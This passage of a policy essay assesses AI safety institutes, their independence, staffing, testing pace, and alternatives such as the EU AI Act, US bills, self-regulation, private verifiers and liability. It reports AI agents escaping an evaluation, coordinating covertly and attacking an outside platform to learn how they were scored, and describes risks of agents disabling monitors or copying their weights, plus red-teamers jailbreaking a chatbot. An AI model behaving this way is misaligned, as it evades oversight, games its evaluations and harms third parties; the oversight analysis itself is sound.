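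CAISI has still published guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026. If its practice is to publish findings about Chinese models and keep those about American models secret, the public will get a lopsided picture even if every report is accurate. The companies' agreements may also partly explain any such imbalance, since they don't cover open Chinese models.

CAISI's leadership has been just as insecure. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. Fall resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Burns's history at Anthropic may have counted against him, but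 the department said only that it had decided to go in another direction.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. ABC News, which carried the story, reported that critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. More money and access to the White House would probably help the centre do better tests, but the public might see less of the results.

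Outsiders have had little success in forcing disclosure. After a freedom of information lawsuit, the Trump administration agreed in September to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project documents about its AI testing framework. It later declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What a "failing" grade for AISI means

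In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) grades six ways of governing AI on six requirements drawn from political theory. Rost rates AISI "adequate" for accountability, "strained" for legitimacy and "failing" for corrigibility. The test for corrigibility is whether anyone outside the company has the authority to correct, constrain or halt an AI system, and AISI has no such authority.

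The grade is fair as a description of AISI's legal powers, but it makes AISI look worse than it should. Rost gives the developers' voluntary commitments the higher grade of "strained" on the same requirement, because companies can correct their own models. Companies can still do this when AISI tests the models, and they have fixed many flaws that AISI reported. Adding an outside tester to a voluntary system cannot make models harder to correct. One grade seems to measure what AISI can do alone, and the other what companies can do. Rost concedes that the companies' grade could reasonably be "failing" too, and that all the grades are one person's judgement.

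The paper's comments on AISI's independence are more useful than the grade. Ministers created AISI without legislation and changed its scope by a political decision, and nothing would replace it if it lost their support. Rost also points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access. This mattered in September 2026, when the public learned from newspapers that Anthropic had not given AISI its latest model. AISI could fix part of this without new powers by regularly publishing which models it has requested and which it has received.

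### An institute that embarrasses the companies it needs

AISI is hard to explain with any simple view of capture. It depends on the goodwill of a few companies, as the 17-day loss of access showed. Yet it keeps publishing results that embarrass them, such as its findings on jailbreaks and cheating and its account of the attacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The last example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the incident involved outsiders who could have made it public themselves. AISI had much more choice about whether to publish its follow-up study, which undermined the most charitable explanation for the model's behaviour. An institute whose judgement had been bought would be very unlikely to publish that finding. I therefore think AISI depends on the companies but does not appear to be captured by them, at least through money.

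Outsiders can see what AISI published but not what it softened or left out. Its main survey of trends doesn't rank companies, which may protect sensitive details or may be partly a condition of access. Harsh findings are also weak evidence that an institute doesn't share developers' outlook. An institute staffed by former developers might be tough on jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, which worry developers too, while paying little attention to biased lending or lost jobs. AISI's record roughly fits that description, but it could look the same if AISI's staff were simply right about which risks are worst.

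The evidence for Premise 6 is therefore stronger on independence from companies than on independence from governments. No developer is known to have stopped either institute from publishing a particular finding, but the US administration reportedly stopped a whole category of reports. AISI has avoided this so far because ministers have chosen not to interfere, and a future government could end its freedom to publish without passing a law.

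### Capture as an argument against stricter rules

Opponents of regulation also accuse large companies of capture when those companies support stricter rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He has since said the same about the legislation that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026.

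A similar accusation concerns the Biden administration. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House technology adviser, brought in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. The shared funding justifies asking questions, but Matheny left the White House in June 2022, months before Anthropic sold any product, so shared beliefs about AI seem a more likely explanation than a plan to protect the company's sales.

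Sacks's charge is consistent with Stigler's theory, which predicts that established companies will welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford. But a company may support a rule because it hurts competitors, because the company thinks the rule is right, or both, so asking who would bear the cost is more useful than asking about motives. A licence that every developer had to buy would protect the largest companies. A duty that applied only to developers spending billions on training would fall mainly on the companies asking for it, although it could still discourage a newcomer from growing to that size.

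Companies that support voluntary testing deserve the same suspicion. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing, according to ABC News. That may be good advice, but a well-funded tester with no legal powers could also suit a developer much better than a regulator would.

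## Whether institutes can keep pace with AI development

Premise 7 of the case for the institutes is that they can keep pace as AI develops. To do this, an institute must finish each test while the result is still useful, write harder tests as models improve, and change its work when the risks change. It could manage one of these and fail at another. An institute can fall behind even if it has no rules to update, so the pacing problem doesn't only affect regulators.

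AISI has mostly finished its tests in time. It studied more than 30 models in roughly its first two years, or a little over one a month. Its two main interruptions in 2026 were the loss of early access in September and the pause in cyber testing, which AISI needed several teams to resolve. Slow testing caused neither interruption. It is less clear whether AISI can keep its tests hard enough or follow risks that arise before a model is ready for outside testing.

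### Money, staff and computing power

DSIT, AISI's former department, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, a 9% cut in cash terms. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 one. The new government may change the plan, but under it AISI will have less money in real terms each year to test models that are improving quickly.

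AISI has about 100 technical experts and 200 staff in all, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a summary of an interview with AISI's chief scientist. CAISI is much smaller. If each employee cost $300,000 in pay and overheads, its $10 million budget would cover about 33 people and nothing else.

| | AISI | CAISI | A leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
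| Yearly budget | £60 million planned | $10 million | Billions of dollars |
| Staff | About 200, half of them technical | Money for about 33 at most, on the assumption above | Thousands |
| Pay for technical staff | About £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 job adverts | Usually below $200,000, under federal pay limits | Often above $300,000, plus shares |

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, more than 80 times the planned yearly budget of the AI Security Institute (AISI). But OpenAI spent most of that money on training models and running them for customers, which an institute doesn't do. Testing can cost far less. At the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, cost about $2,000 in total. AISI also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1 billion.

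AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so expert time is probably scarcer than computing power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They recommend that AISI leave research funding and the use of AI in public services to others. AISI already funds some research through the Alignment Project and has studied how much AI raises productivity at work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest that AISI could do less testing before release, which would free up staff but reduce the work it is best known for.

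### Hiring outside the normal rules

The British civil service normally hires through open competition, which can take months, but AI researchers expect a much faster process. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the kind of specialists AISI wanted usually start work within a week of applying.

The law lets the Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 AISI asked for help, and the two bodies tried "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for agreed types of role without seeking a separate exemption for each person. AISI had to put them through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on the hires. The Commission was satisfied with the results, raised the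 number of exemptions and offered the method to other organisations. It has not said how long AISI now takes to hire someone, so it is hard to tell how much faster the method is.

AISI says it can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Security vetting limits what some of them can do, since the usual clearances require about two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest requires about ten. A researcher who has just moved to Britain may therefore be unable to do the most sensitive work.

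The exemptions also tend to be temporary. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* describes short-term appointments at AISI for skills the civil service lacked, and the Civil Service Commission (2025) lists a head of testing appointed for 24 months. Short contracts bring in people who know how companies currently build models, but some will leave just as they learn how to work in government.

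AISI has recruited faster than it has lost people. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has about three times as many. Nobody seems to have published its staff turnover, but its leadership has changed. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, announced in May 2026 that he would leave for family reasons and start a nonprofit in California. He called the AISI role his favourite job to date in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), so low pay doesn't explain his departure. AISI has also advertised for a director to lead it alongside a chief research officer.

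Institutes compete for the same people, so AISI's success in hiring leaves fewer experts for other governments. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI warned, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that with ordinary recruitment, much of the available talent would go to bodies such as AISI instead of the EU AI Office.

### How fast the models are improving

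*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives the best available estimate of how fast a leading company is moving. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data, and that METR took no payment.

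The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3, so "about twice" is a central guess within a wide range.

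Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

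METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, better models could speed up the work on their successors even more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this. He adds that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human researchers, less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Even if the extrapolation is wrong, the acceleration that has already happened makes an institute's tests go out of date much sooner.

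### Tests that go out of date

Suppose an institute wants a test that the best models cannot yet pass, with tasks k times as long as those they can complete today. The length of task they can complete doubles every D months, and the test takes b months to build. Once finished, it will stay ahead of the models for this many months:

D × log₂(k) − b

The first row of the table uses the eight-month doubling time that AISI found for hacking tasks in 2025 and the five months it spent on Zero Energy. The value of k is invented and is 4 throughout.

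| Doubling time (D) | Building time (b) | Useful life of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 2.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 2.5 months | 5 months | None |

When AI progress doubles in speed but the test takes just as long to build, the test's useful life falls by almost three quarters. Even if AISI also built the test twice as fast, its useful life would halve. This calculation is crude, because METR measured benchmark scores and not the length of hacking tasks, and harder tests may take longer to build. But it fits how briefly Zero Energy was useful as a test.

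An outdated test can still show whether newer models solve it at lower cost. The median cost of solving Zero Energy was 61% lower with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, which would matter to a criminal with a small budget. But the test can't show whether a model could beat a better-defended network.

AISI has tried to save its experts' time with software. AISI's updates list recent tools, including one that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and another that helps people follow an agent's work through a long transcript. AI models could also write and mark more of the tests, but testers may then measure what a machine can mark easily instead of what they most need to know. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's guidance for evaluators, warns of this and recommends checking automated marks against human judgement.

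More staff would not solve every measurement problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's assessment of public models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR is one of the most experienced evaluators outside government, so these difficulties are unlikely to be unique to AISI or the civil service.

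### Risks during training and internal use

Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, so a test just before release comes late. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A 30-day government review ending on the day of the announcement would have started at least 12 days after employees began using the model.

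Some risks arise before a model has any customers. A company may let an AI agent write code, run experiments and use the company's internal computers. An agent that misbehaved could disable the software that monitors it, plant a flaw in the next model or copy its own weights to another computer. A spy could steal the weights before the public knew the model existed. The danger can begin even earlier, during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The model may already be using real tools then, before there is a finished version to test.

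Testers with only outside access to a model can measure some of the abilities it would need to cause harm. They cannot see which systems the company lets it use, or whether anyone there reads the warnings from the tools that monitor it. These differences could make the same model fairly safe in one company and dangerous in another. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends that independent evaluators examine how companies monitor their internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. Congress has been considering whether to place evaluators inside companies by law.

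AISI noticed this shift fairly early. In August 2024 it announced work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. It planned to write them for models more advanced than any that existed then, and included training as one of the settings. In April 2026 it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and that July it described its attempts to get past the monitors that companies use internally. It could test those monitors only because the companies cooperated.

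On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), which sets out the technical practices and controls AISI thinks developers most urgently need while building a model. It argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks now emerge during development itself. AISI wants to work out the details with companies and other technical bodies, including CAISI, and the results could later inform formal standards.

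The proposals are voluntary, and AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. This may make companies more willing to discuss unfinished models. But a company in a hurry can ignore the advice, and outsiders would struggle to notice because most of the relevant systems are private. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts weak controls on training and internal use among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

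At least one developer agrees with the general direction. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. AISI had started work on the same idea two years before, so in this case a small institute was ahead of a company with far more money, though this doesn't show that AISI's work influenced OpenAI.

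### The international network

The institutes could make up for their small size by sharing the work. Their network began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, after which the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government became its coordinator.

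The change removed "safety" from the network's name, as the Americans had already done at home, and narrowed its purpose to measurement. This probably helped keep the United States involved. NIST published the members' first areas of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

Members have also run tests together. The first exercise, in late 2024, was a trial on one of Meta's open models, and the second compared how models behaved in different languages. In July 2025, a third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. Sharing makes sense for languages, because AISI would struggle to judge a model's answers in Korean or Swahili as well as a member that works in the language. Joint testing also lets testers check whether small differences in method change the results.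 But open models are available to everyone, so these exercises don't show that members can share work on an unreleased one.

No general rule requires members to share models or results, and each is bound by its agreements with developers and its own government's secrecy rules. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a piece in which the Canadian institute argues for publishing a test's purpose and methods, but withholding details of jailbreaks and any test questions that could help someone build a weapon or hack a network. That is sensible advice for publication, but another institute would need the withheld material to avoid repeating the work.

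Pairs of institutes can go further. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share research and model access and to exchange staff. In July 2026 their institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Britain has since added agreements with Australia and with Germany, which is not in the network. But neither the network nor the 2024 agreement kept AISI from losing early access that September.

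The network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, 20 months after it was founded. The document explains how to choose an existing test, get a model's best performance on it and record the results. It leaves out most of the work that makes AISI's findings valuable: testing agents and safeguards, studying how much a model helps people, and interpreting results. The guidance will help new evaluators avoid basic mistakes, but it would have been little help to the people building Zero Energy. The members plan to address agents next.

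Shared software has probably saved more work than the meetings. Other governments already use Inspect, and in June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a guide to the rest of its testing system, partly so that others could create their own versions. That system took two years to build, and a new institute can now start from it. AISI and CAISI gain much less, since they already do most of the testing of frontier models and have to spend staff time helping everyone else.

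### Can a small expert body keep up?

Supporters of the institutes can argue that AISI doesn't need to keep pace with everything. A developer has to make a model good at thousands of tasks, while an institute only has to know whether the model has crossed a few dangerous thresholds, such as being able to take over a company's network. Once a model has clearly crossed one, a more exact score adds little to the decision about safeguards. AISI also has only a few frontier developers to watch. METR needed two and a half people to follow Anthropic. At that rate, following five companies would occupy about an eighth of AISI's technical staff.

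A small team with good tools can also find serious flaws. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts using a custom algorithm to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making weaponized anthrax. Better AI models should make such teams more productive, as they do for developers.

The opposing argument is, first, that AISI has to know which thresholds matter before it can test for them. The most serious failure it has seen so far, the attacks on real people in July 2026, happened during a test of something else. Developers also get the best AI models first and have far more computing power to run them. If AI does a growing share of the research, a company can add the equivalent of thousands of researchers by running more copies of its model, and an institute with a flat budget cannot. The time between a warning and the harm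 may also shrink, which would make a test that takes a fixed number of weeks less useful even if the institute runs it perfectly.

Wallich, interviewed in a personal capacity for GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, says that "the gap between capability and oversight is still widening". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also thinks that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage its risks. Even a well-run institute can fall behind when companies speed up, so neither judgement shows that AISI is badly run.

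The argument about thresholds is convincing for hacking, where AISI has seen each large jump in ability within weeks of getting the model. It is weaker for risks inside companies, where the main obstacle is AISI's limited access, which doubling its staff would not change. Premise 7 is therefore fairly sound on finishing tests on time but doubtful on keeping them hard enough. AISI has kept up with the ideas about risks that arise during development, but it depends on the companies to find out what is happening.

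## Stronger powers, self-regulation and private testers as alternatives

An AI safety institute depends on companies to show it their models and to act on what it finds. A regulator could instead demand access by law, or companies could write rules for themselves. Governments could also license private firms to test models, or leave developers alone and let courts make them pay for any harm. A country can combine these options, as the three leading bills in the US Congress do. The table compares typical versions of each option.

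| Arrangement | Who gets access? | Who can stop a release? | How fast can the rules change? | What does it cost developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | The institute, if the company agrees | Only the company | Weeks or months, since it has tests and no rules | Staff time and perhaps a short delay |
| Regulator with legal powers | The regulator, by law | The regulator | Years for a statute, months for codes and guidance | Compliance staff, possible delays and fines |
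| Self-regulation | Auditors whom the company hires | The company, or an industry body if it has that power | Weeks or months, if the companies agree | Whatever they agree to accept |
| Licensed private verifiers | The verifiers, as far as the law or a contract provides | Nobody, unless a regulator acts on the findings | Months for methods, longer for licensing rules | Fees, perhaps several times a year |
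| Liability after harm | Courts and claimants' lawyers, after the event | Usually nobody, though a court can order a company to stop | Slowly, as judges decide cases | Precautions, insurance and any damages |

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives a public body legal power over the largest AI models. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

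The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. For the first year it could not punish anyone, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

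Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. But the Act does not require a licence, so a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval, and the Office's power is mainly to intervene after release.

The Office does not appear to have fined a developer or forced a model off the market, which is unsurprising after four months with its new powers. Those powers were not yet in force when the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026, and the Commission investigated under its law on online platforms instead.

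Such powers can help even if the Office rarely uses them. A company that may have to hand over its test results has a reason to run good tests. It also can't end the relationship when it dislikes a finding, which it can do with AISI.

The usual objection is that legislation is too slow. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, and enforcement began more than five years after the proposal. The Act's defenders can reply that it leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which experts drafted in under a year, and lets the Commission change the computing threshold without a new statute. Both methods are much faster than legislating, though developers replace their best models even more quickly.

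A regulator also has to know what to look for. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for contractors to help it assess dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. So the EU still needs the work an institute does, and has put much of it inside the regulator. The Office doesn't need companies' permission, but they have more reason to be careful about what they tell it.

### Three bills in the US Congress

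Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but the proposals became much stronger during 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests? | Control over release | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
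| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Advanced models need approval before release | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Two Democrats and a Republican |

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Some developers might welcome this, because a statute could give them published criteria and a right of appeal, which they now lack.

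SAFE goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so they would see risks that AISI learns about only if a company cooperates. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies have had their chance to regulate themselves. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that recent voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for enforceable government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

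Legal power is of little use, however, to an agency that can't carry out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a mandatory pre-release assessment is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Tracking the pace of research at five companies, as METR did at Anthropic, would occupy more than a third of the staff that CAISI's budget could support, not counting the staff needed to test models for dangerous abilities.

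Timing is another problem, since most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, developers would make as much progress in that time as they would in about three years at the 2024 and 2025 pace.

As a partial answer, SAFE's sponsors would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. A separate House bill from July would require companies to build a "kill switch", and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the homeland security department could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Such powers place very little burden on developers in normal times. But officials first have to recognise the emergency, probably with help from people who have tested the model, and they cannot recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

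Congress can write bills quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. But the bill was introduced in July, and more than four months later it was still not law.

The December proposals also offer developers less than earlier drafts did. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft combined a similar override with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Companies would therefore face new federal duties without a single set of national rules in return, which will probably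 make them less willing to support the bills.

### Britain's bill and the Manchester Compact

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but its government has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come first.

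In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Burnham's order of events makes some sense, because most leading developers are American and a British law has limited force when the US government objects. The US government would be less likely to object to a law based on principles it had already accepted.

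But the G20 cannot enforce what its members agree, and a text acceptable to all of them may be vague. The companies were slow to keep the voluntary promises they made at Bletchley Park, and governments might be no quicker. Britain could therefore wait a year or more for the compact without any change to AISI.

Britain could take some steps in the meantime without anyone else's consent. Parliament could protect AISI's director from dismissal and require AISI to report whenever a company refuses it access to a model. These measures would place almost no burden on developers, but they wouldn't stop a dangerous release. The compact itself would make institutes more useful, because somebody would have to carry out its independent checks.

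### Self-regulation under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including each company's internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it sets no penalty for a company that violates it.

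Suppose a team wants to let a new model run experiments unsupervised overnight. In a layered system, the team's controls should limit what the model can reach. Internal auditors check that the team uses those controls, outside auditors check the internal auditors' work, and the board hears about serious problems. If each of the four layers independently missed 20% of problems, only 0.16% (0.2⁴) would get past all of them.

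The layers are not independent, though, because the same company appoints or hires the people in each. If commercial pressure made all four fail together in 5% of cases, about 5.2% of problems would get through, more than 30 times as many as if the layers were independent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fifth layer inside the company would help much less than one outside it.

Speed is the accord's main advantage over a statute. The signatories are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, about three months after signing, and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order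 and industry accord*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the companies' joint commitment with the White House a positive step in many ways, though the commitment left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company can keep a promise to police itself while that is easy and drop it when a rival is about to overtake. Boeing's certification of its own aircraft also shows that self-checking can fail even when a regulator has oversight.

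An industry body under government supervision might be more reliable. US stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees FINRA and has to approve most of its rules.

The nuclear industry offers another model. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants and rates them. Insurers consider the ratings, so a bad one can cost an operator money. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have ruined the whole industry. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position because a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them.

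Both bodies work alongside a regulator that can shut a member down, and an AI body would probably need one too. Government supervision would also reduce the risk that an agreement among rivals to delay products would break competition law. An institute could give the regulator technical knowledge and test whether the industry's standards worked. Without an institute, the government would judge the companies' audits mainly on the companies' own evidence.

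### Private verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to check whether AI systems meet set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly American states have taken up the idea. California created an official designation for verifiers in September 2026 but does not require developers to use one. Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by financially independent outsiders.

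Private verifiers could solve the institutes' staffing problem. They can pay staff more than governments can, specialise in different risks and change their methods without waiting for a minister's approval. Competition might also encourage them to develop better tests.

But competition can reward leniency if the company chooses and pays its own verifier. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is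 hard to say which mattered most. AI models are also harder to measure than pollution, but the conflict of interest is the same.

Kalkar and colleagues also want to use a common fund to separate those who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out. Their proposal for access is more novel. A verifier would record in advance what it planned to test and what evidence it needed. A public oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator could settle disputes with a binding decision. If the company still withheld something, the verifier could publish a finding of insufficient evidence, so that refusing access would no longer look like passing the evaluation.

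Those rules would give a private verifier firmer rights than AISI has now, but they don't exist yet, and current arrangements depend on goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

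Verifiers could also struggle to keep up with new releases. Under these proposals, a finding applies only to a particular version of a system and a particular use, and an updated model needs a new review. The original FRONTIER Act required an assessment every six months. A developer assessed in January and July could release a model in February and replace it in May without a verifier ever examining that model. Tying assessments to releases would fix this but cost the developer more.

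Few people can test frontier AI, and many of them share friends, former employers and ideas with the developers. Licensing private verifiers would not change that, so the concern that testers will adopt the developers' outlook applies to verifiers at least as much as to institutes. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

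Verifiers look more useful for the thousands of organisations that buy AI. An employer needs to know whether a model treats its applicants fairly. AISI does not test this, and a score on hacking tasks can't show it. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to cover such everyday uses. Several of them work for organisations in the field, so they could benefit from a bigger market, but the need is real. Verifiers could take on work that institutes neglect. Somebody would still have to check the verifiers' methods, and an institute is a natural choice.

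### Liability after harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The "kill switch" bill followed that month (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

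California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, other developers will have a strong reason to isolate their agents properly, even without a statute specifying how.

Liability is appealing because no official has to guess which test matters or keep a rulebook up to date. A company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest ways to prevent it, and it usually knows its own systems better than a regulator does. The economist Steven Shavell made that point in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He also argued that liability works badly when a company can't afford to pay for the harm it causes or when it may escape being sued.

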